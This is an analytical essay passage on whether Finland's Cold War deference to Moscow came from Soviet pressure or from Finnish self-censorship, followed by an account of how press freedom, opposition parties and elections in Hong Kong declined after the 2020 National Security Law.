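Singleton, a British academic who had visited Finland regularly since 1949, thought "Finlandization" was a myth. He pointed to Finland's market economy and its lively multi-party democracy, where the two wings of the Communist Party attacked each other in public and the conservatives had just made large gains. In the first nine months of 1980, 64 per cent of Finnish exports went to the EEC and the smaller European Free Trade Association, and 18 per cent went to the Soviet bloc. The diplomat Max Jakobson remarked that to Americans, a prosperous Western democracy next door to the Soviet Union looked like an Indian rope trick, "a clever thing to do, but not quite believable" (quoted by Olson in *Between East and West*).

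Singleton is right that Finland was not turning into a Soviet republic, but this answers only the most extreme critics. The conservatives gained votes in 1979 and still stayed out of government. Singleton also wrote that Finnish-Soviet relations had not been strained in the previous ten years, but the Soviet ambassador had complained bitterly to Kekkonen about the EEC agreement in 1973, and the Soviet defence minister had asked for joint military exercises in 1978. Both conversations were private, so an outsider in 1981 could easily have missed the strain.

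He also maintains that the Finnish government called for Soviet troops to leave Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, though without attacking the Soviet Union directly. Holmila and Ahonen say the Finns were officially silent about both invasions. The accounts may differ only in emphasis, but some Finnish statements went beyond tact. In 1971, according to Laqueur, the foreign minister, Väinö Leskinen, called the way the Warsaw Pact and NATO had handled the Czechoslovak crisis a "triumph of European understanding".

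The defenders' better argument is that louder protests would have achieved nothing. Western governments condemned the invasions of 1956 and 1968 but sent no help, and Finns said that moral condemnation from Finland would not have helped the victims either. Finnish caution was also sometimes calculated. In 1969 the government overruled a power company that wanted a West German or American nuclear reactor, and ordered Soviet ones as part of a wider trade deal. Finnish engineers fitted them with their own safety and automation equipment, and Finland bought its next two reactors from Sweden.

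It is less clear that deference preserved Finnish independence. Stalin had already decided in 1944–45 not to annex the country. Laqueur suggests he held back because he did not want a conflict with the West before the war was over, and because Finland mattered less strategically than other territories, had fought hard and would have been difficult to absorb, and could serve as a showcase for Soviet goodwill. Deference may have helped Finland keep its independence afterwards, but none of these reasons depended on what Finnish newspapers printed decades later.

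### The case against the Finns themselves

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Holmila and Ahonen defend much of Finland's foreign policy but argue that the limits on Finnish sovereignty came mainly from Finns, not the Soviets. They think Laqueur was wrong about who could govern, because President Kekkonen's opinion decided the matter. According to Singleton, Kekkonen told members of parliament as early as 1960 that whoever was against him was "against friendship with the Soviet Union".

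Several of Holmila and Ahonen's examples are hard to blame on Moscow. In 1973, on the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary, Kekkonen began promoting the idea that Finland could have avoided the Winter War by signing a similar treaty in 1938. Schoolbooks moved closer to the Soviet view of history, and Finns learned that their independence had been a gift from Lenin. Tauno Tiusanen, an economist who had described how badly the Soviet economy was doing, felt that he had to leave the country. Before the 1982 presidential election, the chairman of the Centre Party talked to Soviet officials about trade deals that would have improved his party's chances. When this came out years later, parliament's constitutional committee rejected any charge of treason. The two are not surprised, because every major party had looked for benefits from its Soviet contacts.

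Yuri Deryabin, a Soviet diplomat who later became Russia's ambassador in Helsinki, supports them. He wrote in his 1997 memoir that Finnish leaders, including Kekkonen, knew that Moscow sorted Finnish politicians into friends and enemies, and that they took unscrupulous advantage of it. A former Soviet official has an obvious motive for blaming the Finns, but the Centre Party's conversations suggest he was not inventing it.

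Holmila and Ahonen overstate their case on who could govern. In 1958 and 1970 Moscow objected explicitly, and Finns gave way. The evidence favours a mainly Finnish decision only in 1979, when Soviet officials in Helsinki disagreed among themselves. The simplest reading is that Moscow established the veto and Kekkonen later applied it.

The lack of a Soviet demand does not prove that an act was voluntary. Someone who obeys without an order may still be obeying because of an earlier punishment, and every Finnish politician had seen one in 1958. Asking who gained helps distinguish Soviet pressure from domestic motives. Nearly everyone in Finland lost from the oil cut-off, so Soviet pressure probably explains what the country conceded to end it. It explains less when a politician called a rival anti-Soviet and then took his place in government, because the politician gained directly. Many cases,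 such as a publisher dropping a book, fall between the two.

### When Finns refused

Critics who blame the Finns have to show that Finland could have refused more often. The best early evidence is Paasikivi's dismissal of the communist interior minister, Yrjö Leino, after parliament censured him in the spring of 1948 over the return of alleged war criminals to the Soviet Union and the packing of the security police. Communists responded with strikes in the industries that produced reparations. President Truman, among others, expected the Soviet Union to use the disruption as a pretext to intervene, but it did not.

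After the July 1948 election, Fagerholm formed a government of Social Democrats alone. The Soviet Union disliked and constantly criticised it, but Paasikivi stood by it. Holmila and Ahonen date this to 1949–51, but Paasikivi probably defended the government in 1948–50. Singleton writes that it took office after the 1948 election and that Kekkonen was prime minister almost continuously during Paasikivi's second term, which began in 1950.

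In October 1946 Paasikivi wrote in his diary that Finns had to put up with lies and "cannot tell the truth", and he feared that this was destroying the nation's soul. But between 1948 and 1950 he kept a government that Moscow disliked, while in 1958 Kekkonen gave up one led by the same prime minister. Holmila and Ahonen think this contrast shows that Finland could have acted differently. The comparison is strong but not exact. In 1958 Moscow cut off oil and held up trade, whereas in the earlier period Finland was still delivering reparations, which Moscow did not want to interrupt. The 1958 government was also a coalition that fell when Kekkonen's old party withdrew, and Kekkonen himself disliked it.

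The armed forces resisted more consistently. In 1974 and again in 1978, the Soviet Union pressed them to accept an association agreement and joint exercises. The commander-in-chief, General Lauri Sutela, who favoured the West, refused. He sometimes kept Kekkonen uninformed because he feared that the president would give in. In July 1978 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, visited Finland and proposed a joint exercise in either country. Finland 100's *Important dates*, a chronology for the centenary of Finnish independence, credits Kekkonen with refusing because the exercise would not fit Finnish neutrality. Both men could have refused, but the two accounts disagree about which of them was more likely to give in.

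Sutela's predecessor had taken the opposite position. He asked the Soviets to support a plan to "democratise" the armed forces, as the far left wanted, and in return promised to interpret the FCMA Treaty more flexibly than usual. Kekkonen dismissed him, apparently more for going behind his back than for what he had offered. So Finland's firmness on its most important security question depended partly on which general held the post.

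In November 1978 Kekkonen publicly denied true reports that Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, had proposed a joint military exercise. The denial spared Moscow some embarrassment, but it also kept Finns from learning that their country had refused the proposal and suffered nothing for it. If editors had known this, they might have judged differently what they could safely publish.

The refusals whose outcomes are reasonably clear are these:

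| When | What Finns did | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Paasikivi dismissed the communist interior minister | Did not intervene |
| 1948–50 | Paasikivi kept a Social Democratic government | Criticised it constantly |
| 1958 | Fagerholm formed a coalition that Moscow opposed | Cut off oil and delayed trade; the government fell |
| Before 1969 | Kekkonen declined to call a European security conference | Asked several times; Finland proposed one in 1969 |
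| 1970 | Kekkonen objected to the ambassador's meddling | Recalled the ambassador |
| 1974 | The armed forces rejected joint exercises | Backed down, but asked again |
| 1978 | Sutela and Kekkonen rejected joint exercises | Backed down |
| 1985–86 | A publisher printed Paasikivi's diaries | Protested |

Halmesvirta (2025) cites the memoirs of Viktor Vladimirov, the KGB officer in Helsinki, for the requests about a conference. Kekkonen feared that calling one would compromise Finnish neutrality, and not all European states could have taken part at the time. The Soviet ambassador and President Koivisto both tried to stop publication of the diaries. Kalevi Sorsa, again prime minister, asked why Finland was sawing off the branch it sat on, but the harm he feared did not occur.

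### The agreement nobody tested

In July 1972, Finland announced talks with the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (CMEA), the Soviet bloc's economic union, hoping to soften Soviet objections to its trade agreement with the EEC. It signed agreements with both in 1973. Holmila and Ahonen consider the CMEA agreement economically useless, and think "probably not a lot" would have happened if Finland had refused it and signed only with the EEC.

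While the outcome was still open, Ekedahl had considered an even bolder refusal, in which Finland signed the EEC agreement despite a Soviet veto. She thought military action unlikely. Moscow could have cut off oil again, but if the Finns had publicised this it would have damaged the Soviet peace campaign in Europe, perhaps more than the agreement was worth. She thought the main obstacle was psychological inhibition. Her forecast is good evidence for Holmila and Ahonen because she made it at the time and had no part in Finnish quarrels, but she would not have had to live with the consequences if she was wrong. The CMEA agreement also did Finland little harm, mainly to its reputation in the West, so a cautious government had little reason to find out what would happen without it.

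### Why the refusals prove so little

Seven of the eight refusals in the table brought no serious reprisal, but eight cases are too few to show that the risk was small. If every refusal had a 10 per cent chance of provoking a serious reprisal, eight refusals would produce at most one about 81 per cent of the time. If the chance were 30 per cent, they would do so about 26 per cent of the time. The Finnish record fits a modest risk best but cannot rule out a considerable one, and a government that feared occupation could reasonably have cared about the difference.

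Finns also chose when to refuse, and presumably did so when they thought they could get away with it. By the 1970s Moscow wanted good relations with Western Europe, and a quarrel with a small neutral neighbour would have hurt that effort. The table has no cases from the worst months of the Berlin crisis or the weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and it cannot include refusals that Finns judged too dangerous to attempt.

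Refusing Moscow on one matter may have been safe only because Finland complied on others. Ekedahl concluded from the ambassador's recall that Moscow cared most about keeping Kekkonen and his cooperation in foreign policy, and would give way on other matters to protect them. If Finland had refused on everything, Moscow would have had less reason to give way. But this argument also weakens the defenders' case, because Moscow valued Kekkonen's foreign policy far more than a Helsinki publisher's silence. Finns could probably have spoken more freely at home without putting that policy at risk. The publication of *The Gulag Archipelago* in Tampere and of Paasikivi's diaries supports this, though two books are limited evidence.

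### What ordinary Finns thought

Jakobson often observed that ordinary Finns were fairly immune to Finlandization. He considered it a disease of the elite, and thought the pro-Soviet camp looked larger than it was because it was loud and sure of Soviet backing. He borrowed the phrase "new danger years" for the 1970s from the communist leader Aarne Saarinen, but he saw the danger in Finns' own "internal submission, compliance and surrender", as Arter reports. Jakobson knew the elite from inside and had suffered from the system he described, since Moscow had blocked his candidacy for secretary-general of the United Nations in the early 1970s.

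Ekedahl, on the other hand, judged in 1972 that most Finns believed the policy had been necessary and successful, and that this was a main reason it continued. She gives no poll figures. The two views are compatible if people approved of the foreign policy but disliked the politicking that came with it, which is roughly what Holmila and Ahonen suggest. Time quotes Leila Lotti, a research director at the Finnish branch of Gallup, as saying that Soviet trade had helped Finland "tremendously", but that was her own opinion and not a survey result. Surveys from the period would also need care, because people who were guarded in public may have been guarded with an interviewer.

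Secret ballots are a better guide to Finnish opinion than public statements. The communist-led People's Democratic League won 49 of the 200 seats in parliament in 1945 and 35 in 1979. The Rural Party made its breakthrough in 1970, and Arter thinks some of its voters liked its leader, Vennamo, because he seemed covertly pro-Western and detested President Kekkonen. In 1979 the conservatives had their best result up to then. Voters were moving away from the parties closest to Moscow while governments stayed much the same. But people also vote on issues such as prices and farming. The 1978 presidential election is weak evidence of opinion because all six major parties backed Kekkonen.

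In everyday life Finns preferred Western films, books, goods and holidays. In January 1991, after Soviet forces killed civilians in Lithuania, demonstrators in Helsinki demanded Koivisto's resignation because he would not support the Baltic states. But the public was not entirely immune to Soviet influence. Finns celebrated the centenary of Lenin's birth across the country in 1970, and many young radicals sincerely admired the Soviet Union. Holmila and Ahonen think that most Finns gradually stopped noticing problems that were obvious to foreigners. Blaming only the elite also lets other Finns overlook their own part.

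### What the archives can and cannot settle

Soviet records from the Brezhnev years would help most in answering this question, but they are still closed. Historians could use them to check whether officials in Moscow had asked for particular concessions or had merely heard of them from Finns who wanted something. *Finlandization: Myths and reality*, a 2023 essay by a former reporter for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, expects the records to stay closed at least until Vladimir Putin leaves power. It also says that in the early 1970s the Soviet ambassador, Aleksei Belyakov, secretly ordered the Finnish communist leaders to start preparing a change to socialism. The order had no effect, but if this account is right, Moscow was trying to impose more than the Finnish public knew, and people who later called the Soviet threat a hoax were judging from incomplete evidence.

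Finland's entry into NATO may give historians access to the alliance's files on the country. The files might show whether NATO expected Finland to fight or to let Soviet forces use Lapland, whether it had plans to help, and whether it had aimed tactical nuclear weapons at Finnish territory. The essay offers only guesses on these questions. The answers matter because Finnish leaders assumed that nobody would come to their aid. If NATO had serious plans to help, Finns overestimated their isolation. If it planned to bomb Lapland, their fear of any European war was well founded. But Western planners could not have known how Moscow would react to a Finnish schoolbook or a coalition with conservatives in it.

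Finns still argue over this question, and the debate has now reached readers abroad. *Autopsy of Post-Finlandization* (Virkki 2026) looks to Finland for the roots of Europe's appeasement of Russia. Finnish records may settle more of the debate than foreign ones. Where letters, diaries or minutes survive, historians can check whether a Soviet request came before a Finnish concession, but not how Brezhnev would have responded if the Finns had refused.

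## What happened to speech and politics in Hong Kong after 2020?

Within about five years of the National Security Law, Hong Kong lost its main opposition newspaper, its opposition parties and its competitive elections. Beijing and the Hong Kong government did much of this directly, through arrests, trials and new election rules. But editors, librarians and party members also gave up things that no court had ordered them to. Some newspapers had become cautious well before 2020.

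### Self-censorship before the law

After the 1997 handover, reporters often asked officials aggressive questions even though the owners of their outlets were pro-Beijing, according to Macau Daily Times' *Red lines and increasing self-censorship reshape once freewheeling press scene* (2026), an Associated Press report. The owners had reasons to support Beijing, since many did business in mainland China and some sat on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises Beijing. In 2016 the mainland technology company Alibaba bought the South China Morning Post, the city's main English-language newspaper. An owner with such ties could lose a contract or a conference seat because of an article, without any official contacting the editor.

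In January 2014 the management of Ming Pao, a respected Chinese-language daily, replaced its editor, Kevin Lau, and the staff protested because they suspected a political motive. Around the same time HSBC and Standard Chartered stopped advertising in Apple Daily, the popular pro-democracy paper that Jimmy Lai had founded in 1995. An executive at Lai's company said that Beijing's office in Hong Kong had asked the banks to stop, but the banks called the decision commercial. The case resembles the Finnish hosiery maker's decision to keep its advertisements out of Uusi Suomi. In late 2015 five men connected with a shop that sold gossipy books about Chinese leaders disappeared, one of them from Hong Kong, and turned up in mainland custody.

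The Hong Kong Journalists Association (HKJA), a trade union, began an annual press freedom index in 2013, when journalists gave the city about 42 points out of 100. In the survey's third year, according to the South China Morning Post, the 446 journalists surveyed gave it 38.2, and 85 per cent of media workers thought press freedom had declined over the past year. Hong Kong therefore had a self-censorship problem before the security law, although Apple Daily could still attack the government every day.

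### What the National Security Law forbids

The 2020 national security law created four groups of offences, each with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Secession means trying to separate Hong Kong from China, with or without force. Subversion means overthrowing or seriously obstructing the Chinese or Hong Kong government by force or by "other unlawful means". Terrorism covers violence and sabotage for political ends. Collusion includes asking a foreign country to impose sanctions or carry out "other hostile activities", and working with foreigners to stir up hatred of the government by unlawful means.

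An editor can guess fairly well what the law means by terrorism, but it is much harder to tell whether an interview with a foreign politician who favours sanctions is collusion. Courts would normally settle such questions over time, but Hong Kong's do so slowly, and the standing committee of China's legislature can override them by interpreting the law. It used this power in December 2022, after the courts had allowed Lai to hire a British barrister. Judges from a list chosen by the city's leader hear the cases, usually without a jury, and grant bail only if satisfied that the defendant will not endanger national security again. Defendants can therefore spend years in jail before learning whether what they did was a crime.

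In July 2020 about 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary that the opposition held to pick candidates for the legislature. Some of the organisers hoped to win a majority and vote down the budget, which under the Basic Law could force the city's leader to resign. Prosecutors charged 47 democrats with conspiracy to commit subversion. The court acquitted two and sentenced the other 45 to prison terms ranging from four years and two months to ten years. It held that "other unlawful means" did not have to involve violence, and that using a constitutional power for this purpose could be unlawful. The Court of Appeal has since allowed eleven of the defendants to take their case to the Court of Final Appeal, according to the Hong Kong politics blog *In the courts* (biglychee, 2026).

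Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenage activist, was due for release in January 2027 after serving his sentence in that case. In November 2026 a court gave him ten more years for collusion, and he has appealed, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026). In a statement before the sentencing, Wong said he had thought it was legal to repost other people's social media posts and to ask foreign companies to consider ending business with the Hong Kong police, but later realised he was wrong. He may have said this to get a lighter sentence. Still, he was one of the city's most closely watched activists, and if he misjudged what the law allowed, less experienced people could easily do so too.

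### The 2024 security law

Article 23 of the Basic Law had always required Hong Kong to pass its own security law. The government tried in 2003 and gave up after huge protests. In March 2024 a legislature without an opposition passed one unanimously, less than two weeks after receiving the bill. The law covers treason, insurrection, sabotage, theft of state secrets, foreign interference and sedition. Its definition of state secrets is broad enough to include information about major policy decisions and economic development.

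Sedition was already a crime under a colonial-era law that prosecutors revived in 2020. The 2024 law raised the maximum sentence for a first offence from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with a foreign force, and made clear that prosecutors need not prove an intention to incite violence. For an ordinary journalist, the 2024 law may matter more than the 2020 national security law, because criticism of the government is closer to sedition than to secession. The Standard's *Press freedom in Hong Kong hits 11 year low* (2024) reports that 92 per cent of journalists in the HKJA survey, but only 39 per cent of the public, expected the new law to affect press freedom significantly.

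### Apple Daily, Stand News and Jimmy Lai

Police arrested Lai in August 2020, and he has been in custody almost continuously since that December. In June 2021, police raided Apple Daily, arrested its senior executives and froze $2.3 million of its assets. The paper could no longer pay its staff and closed within days. Its closure is evidence of censorship rather than self-censorship, because nobody at the paper chose to close it.

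Stand News, an online outlet, closed in December 2021 after a similar raid. In 2024 a court convicted two of its editors, Chung Pui-kuen and Patrick Lam, of conspiring to publish seditious material, the first such conviction since the handover. Prosecutors relied on 17 articles, and the judge found 11 of them seditious. The editors did not learn which 11 until more than two and a half years after the site closed, so they had been in much the same position as the editor with 100 stories in the worked example.

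Police had not raided Citizen News, a smaller site run by veteran journalists, but it shut itself down in January 2022, days after the raid on Stand News. Its founders said they could no longer tell what was safe to publish and worried about their staff. This was anticipatory compliance, but after that raid it was also a reasonable precaution.

In December 2025 three judges convicted Lai of two counts of conspiracy to collude with foreign forces and one of conspiracy to publish seditious articles. In February 2026 they sentenced him to 20 years, the longest term so far under the National Security Law. His co-defendants, including six former Apple Daily executives, had all pleaded guilty and received terms ranging from six years and three months to ten years, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hong Kong*, a country profile in its annual report on digital news.

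Lai's lawyers confirmed that he will not appeal against his conviction or sentence but gave no reason, according to Associated Press' *Hong Kong ex-media mogul Jimmy Lai will not appeal national security conviction*. He did win an appeal in a separate fraud case. The government is now trying to seize more than HK$120 million in bank deposits and company shares that it connects with his crimes, and The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) adds that this includes the fine he paid in the fraud case. Lai's lawyer argued that the forfeiture would be an extra punishment, whereas the law intended it to be preventive. The judges have put off their decision for up to six months, as The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026) reports. Lai is 78 or 79, so he may well die in prison whatever the court decides.

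### The public broadcaster, libraries and universities

The government could change public institutions without prosecuting anyone. In 2021 it put a career civil servant with no experience in journalism in charge of Radio Television Hong Kong (RTHK), a government department once known for asking awkward questions. Since 2020 RTHK has adopted new editorial guidelines, deleted material from its archives and cancelled news and satirical programmes, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong gov’t and Reporters Without Borders trade barbs* (2026). Yet CUHK's *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025 (Hong Kong)* (2025) found that 71.3 per cent of respondents trusted RTHK, more than any other news brand. Perhaps they remember its earlier reputation or mostly use it for weather and traffic. They may also think its news is accurate, which it could be even if it leaves things out.

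Public libraries withdrew books by Joshua Wong and other democrats for review within days of the National Security Law. In 2023 Ming Pao compared the catalogue with an earlier list of political titles and found that about 40 per cent were missing. The city's leader, John Lee, replied that people could still buy such books in shops. Finland was in roughly the same position after 1944, when librarians had locked away books that readers might still find elsewhere. Lee's statement has since become less true. In 2026 police raided independent bookshops and arrested five people, two of them journalists, over allegedly seditious publications, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Hong Kong arrests journalists in bookstore security raid*.

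In July 2020 the University of Hong Kong dismissed the legal scholar Benny Tai, who later received the heaviest sentence of the 47 democrats. In December 2021 it removed a sculpture commemorating the people killed in Beijing in 1989, citing legal advice and safety. Other campuses took down similar memorials the same week. Several universities stopped recognising their student unions or collecting fees for them. The National Security Law requires universities to teach national security, but it has no provision on sculptures. Administrators may have received private instructions, guessed what Beijing wanted or welcomed an excuse to act.

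### Elections with approved candidates

In the district council elections of November 2019, at the height of the protests, 71 per cent of registered voters took part and pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 councils. The government postponed the legislative election due in September 2020 because of the pandemic, and in March 2021 Beijing changed the electoral rules.

| How members reach the Legislative Council | Before 2021 | Since 2021 |
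|---|---|---|
| Direct election in geographical districts | 35 | 20 |
| Election by professional and business sectors | 35 | 30 |
| Choice by the Election Committee | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

The Election Committee, whose 1,500 members are nearly all loyal to Beijing, also chooses the city's leader. Under the old system, ordinary voters filled 40 of 70 seats, or 57 per cent, including five sector seats elected by the whole electorate. They now fill 20 of 90, or 22 per cent. Each of the ten districts elects two members, and each voter has one vote, so a camp that wins 55 or 60 per cent of the vote will usually get only one of the two seats. If the democrats could stand and won that share everywhere, they would have about ten of the 90 seats.

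In practice, opposition candidates cannot stand for the legislature. A candidate for any seat needs nominations from all five sectors of the Election Committee, including one made up of delegates to national bodies. A vetting committee of senior officials then decides whether the candidate is a "patriot", with advice from a national security committee that relies on the police. No court can review a rejection based on that advice. The vetting committee rarely has to reject anyone. In 2021 it turned down one of 154 applicants, because he held a government post, but the main opposition parties had not put anyone forward. Moscow never had this much control over Finnish elections. Parties it disliked could stand and gain votes, though they stayed out of government.

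Turnout fell from 58 per cent in the 2016 legislative election to 30 per cent in 2021, the lowest since the handover. In December 2025 it was about 32 per cent, but the electoral roll had shrunk by more than 300,000, so slightly fewer people voted, about 1.32 million compared with 1.35 million in 2021. Emigration explains little of the drop since 2016. Even if 300,000 people on the 2021 roll had left the city and would all have voted had they stayed, turnout would have been only about 37 per cent. Staying at home is one of the few safe ways to express an opinion, because urging others to boycott an election or cast blank ballots is a crime, and the Court of Final Appeal has upheld that law. But abstainers also include people who were bored by a contest between similar candidates.

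### Why the opposition parties dissolved

Demosisto, Joshua Wong's party, disbanded on 30 June 2020, hours before anyone in Hong Kong could read the full text of the National Security Law. Other groups lasted longer. The Professional Teachers' Union, which had about 95,000 members, closed in 2021 after mainland state media called it a tumour and the Education Bureau cut ties with it. *Freedoms wither in Hong Kong* (Eckert, 2025), an article for the US-funded Radio Free Asia, attributes the disbanding of parties, unions and civic groups to the threat of the law. That is probably right for most of them, though the threat took different forms.

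In November 2020 the government expelled four democrats from the legislature, and the other democrats resigned in protest. In 2021 it required district councillors to swear loyalty, and the press carried warnings that anyone disqualified might have to repay years of salary. The warnings were effective because nobody could be sure whether they were true. More than 200 councillors resigned, many before taking the oath.

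The Civic Party voted to dissolve in 2023 after nobody would serve on its executive committee. It had lost several of its best-known members to prison or exile, and it could not win seats. The League of Social Democrats closed in June 2025, citing immense political pressure. The Democratic Party, founded in 1994 and once the largest opposition party, voted to disband in December 2025. Senior members had told reporters that Chinese officials or intermediaries had warned them to close it. If they are right, Beijing wanted more than to keep the party out of office, since a party with no seats could still have raised money, held press conferences and reminded voters of an alternative.

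### What the press surveys measure

The Hong Kong Journalists Association (HKJA) index combines a questionnaire for working journalists about press freedom and recent events with a telephone poll of about 1,000 randomly selected members of the public. The journalists' score fell from 32.1 in 2021 to 26.2 in 2022, 25.7 in 2023 and 25.0 in 2024, when 251 of them replied. The public's score stayed around 42 from 2019 to 2024, when it was 42.2. In October 2025 the HKJA reported that the journalists' score had risen slightly.

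The score fell most between 2021 and 2022, after Apple Daily and Stand News closed. The closures are a plausible cause, but the sample also changed. Only 169 media workers took part in 2022, according to the International Federation of Journalists, and Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reports that some journalists feared retribution for filling in an HKJA questionnaire. If the most frightened people did not reply, and others had emigrated, the true score was probably lower than 26.2. On the other hand, journalists willing to answer a union that state-backed media call a "fake union" may be more critical than their colleagues, which would make the score too low.

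Security officials have since put more pressure on the HKJA. Asked about the union in August 2026, the security secretary, Chris Tang, warned people who endanger national security: "I will nail you, and you will bear the consequences." At least six pro-Beijing outlets attacked the union over five days, according to the media newsletter Lingua Sinica, quoted in *Pro-govt media against journalists* (biglychee, 2026). The Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, which ran the index with the union in 2024, suspended its self-funded research in early 2025 after police searched its office and questioned its head.

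Journalists and the public may also differ because only journalists see what newspapers leave out. The HKJA's chair, Selina Cheng, gave this explanation to Domino Theory, an online magazine, and said it would take "a very discerning eye" to notice what was missing. Philipp Lutscher, a political scientist who has studied censorship in Egypt, told the magazine that people might also have lost interest in politics and read less about it. He suggested checking this against visits to news websites. Under either explanation, the public's steady score is weak evidence that the press has not changed.

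The Foreign Correspondents' Club surveys its journalist members anonymously. The 2025 figures come from the club's *FCC Statement on Results of FCC’s Press Freedom Survey 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Hong Kong Free Press's *Two-thirds of journalists report worsening Hong Kong press climate, FCC survey finds* (2026).

| Members who said that | 2025 (69 replies) | 2026 (78 replies) |
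|---|---|---|
| Their working environment had become worse | 62% | 67% |
| Sources had become less willing to be quoted | 64% | more than 50% |
| They had a clear sense of which subjects are sensitive | 78% | 65% |
| They were slightly concerned about arrest or prosecution | 52% | 50% |
| They were very concerned about it | 6% | 9% |

The club's results cannot show that conditions worsened faster in 2026. The samples are so small that chance could easily produce the five-point gap between 62 and 67 per cent, even if the club had picked respondents at random, which it did not. The 2025 survey also covered a longer period, about a year and a half, and the 2026 survey took place soon after Lai's sentence, when members were likely to be gloomy. The 13-point drop in respondents who knew which subjects are sensitive is more interesting, but could also be chance. If it is real, the red line has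 become less clear after six years of enforcement, although court rulings should have made it clearer.

In 2025, 65 per cent of members said they had censored themselves in the previous 18 months, and 18 per cent said they had done so considerably. They mostly work for foreign employers and often hold foreign passports, so they have more protection than local reporters. But they may also be quicker to notice and admit self-censorship.

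Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation based in Paris, ranked Hong Kong 18th in 2002, 73rd in 2019, 80th in 2021 and 148th in 2022. Since 2025 it has been 140th of 180. RSF compared fewer countries in 2002, and it changed its method in 2022, so the 68-place fall that year reflects both a real change and the new method. Cédric Alviani, RSF's East Asia director, told Hong Kong Free Press (2023) that the rise to 140th in 2023 was mostly an adjustment after the sharp drop, and that Hong Kong had scored the same or lower on three of five indicators. In 2025 Hong Kong's score fell into the "very serious" category for the first time, mainly because of the political indicator, according to Grundy (2025), in *Hong Kong falls to 140th in global press freedom index*. The score barely changed the following year, from 39.86 to 39.49. The index is an expert assessment by an organisation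 that campaigns for Lai's release, so it is good evidence of what informed critics think but not an independent check on their views.

A different index, with more mixed results, ranked Hong Kong 37th overall for journalists' safety in 2025, with low scores for psychological and digital safety. Francis Lee, a journalism professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said in the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong ranks 37th overall for journalists’ safety in new global index* (2025) that very few journalists had been arrested and detained, though long detention before trial had become normal in security cases.

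All these surveys ask people directly about a dangerous subject, which a list experiment would avoid. The researcher gives half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and asks only how many each person agrees with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and no one has had to reveal a view on it. The method needs large samples. If answers vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be about 45 percentage points with the club's 78 members and about 12 with 1,000 members of the public. A list experiment could therefore improve the HKJA's telephone poll but not the club's survey.

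Where researchers can observe behaviour, it is a better guide than what people tell them, but it does not reveal motives either. In the Twitter study, sensitive posts disappeared from Taipei accounts, but this does not show whether the owners were afraid for themselves or for somebody in Hong Kong.

### Fear, deference, emigration and money

A critical story could be missing from a Hong Kong newspaper for any of four reasons. The reporter or editor may fear prosecution. The owner may block a legal story to please Beijing. The journalist who would have written it may have emigrated, or the paper may no longer be able to afford to report it.

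Coverage of a 2025 fire gives some idea of how these pressures work together. On 26 November a fire at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Tai Po, killed 168 people. Reporters interviewed residents, investigated the scaffolding netting that had helped the fire spread and questioned the government's oversight. Cheng found this encouraging. Then police arrested people who were not journalists, for allegedly seditious posts and for organising a petition. Police summoned Bruce Liu on the day of a press conference he had helped to plan about the fire, and it did not take place. Ellie Yuen, whose post questioning the regulators had gone viral, stopped writing about the fire for what she called "obvious reasons". On 6 December Beijing's national security office summoned foreign news organisations and accused some of spreading false information. A pro-Beijing newspaper's investigation into the maintenance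 project is no longer on its website.

Lee concluded that reporters had fewer people to interview after the arrests, and that the press is only partly to blame when a viewpoint is missing from coverage: "No one is willing to speak." In any count of critical articles, this would look like newspapers holding back, although the police had silenced their sources. Such a count would probably have found plenty of criticism in late November and much less in mid-December. Coverage naturally fades over two weeks, but that would not explain why a published investigation disappeared.

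Officials can also create fear without mentioning speech. According to the HKJA, tax inspectors have audited at least seven independent outlets and 20 individuals, including some journalists' relatives, and demanded about HK$1.7 million. The tax department says a person's occupation does not affect its reviews. The HKJA has stopped publishing the names of its executive committee.

Deference is harder to prove, because an owner who wants to please Beijing can say he was obeying the law. In 2023 Ming Pao ended the cartoonist Zunzi's daily strip after about 40 years, following a series of public complaints from government departments. No court had ruled against the cartoons. According to Chan, in *Hong Kong*, some columnists stopped writing, and Ming Pao added disclaimers to its opinion pages. One respondent to the club's 2026 survey said that editors now cut even non-political people who question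 a policy. The security laws do not clearly require such cuts.

The Wall Street Journal dismissed Selina Cheng in 2024, soon after she became chair of the HKJA. Cheng said a supervisor had told her that the paper's staff should not be seen to campaign for press freedom in a place like Hong Kong. ABC News' *Hong Kong court convicts publisher of deterring reporter from taking union role* (2026) reports that a Hong Kong court convicted the newspaper's publisher in September 2026 of deterring her from taking up the union role. Hong Kong's labour law still protected a critic of the government's press policy against an American employer in this case, where national security was not at issue.

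Emigration makes Hong Kong's press quieter even if no individual journalist becomes more timid. More than 1,000 journalists have lost their jobs since 2020, and many of them have left the city, according to Hong Kong Free Press. In a journalist club's 2025 survey, more than 30 per cent of members were considering leaving and nearly 6 per cent had plans to, according to Global Voices' *A journalist club survey finds press freedom in Hong Kong has plunged* (2025). Readers can still get some of the reporting that the city's newsrooms have lost, because Initium Media and Pulse HK moved abroad, where they can print what they like. But journalists abroad are further from their sources, and those who stay are on average more cautious.

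Hong Kong's newspapers would have had money problems in any case, because newspaper advertising has declined nearly everywhere. Both Ming Pao and the Hong Kong Economic Times have made substantial losses. The decline has a political effect because of who still advertises. Lee says that newspapers are more afraid of offending big companies, many of which value the mainland market and good relations with the government. TVB, the largest television broadcaster, expects a profit of more than HK$50 million after years of losses, partly because its dramas have done well on mainland streaming platforms. Its news programmes cannot be shown there, but they could now harm the mainland business that pays for them.

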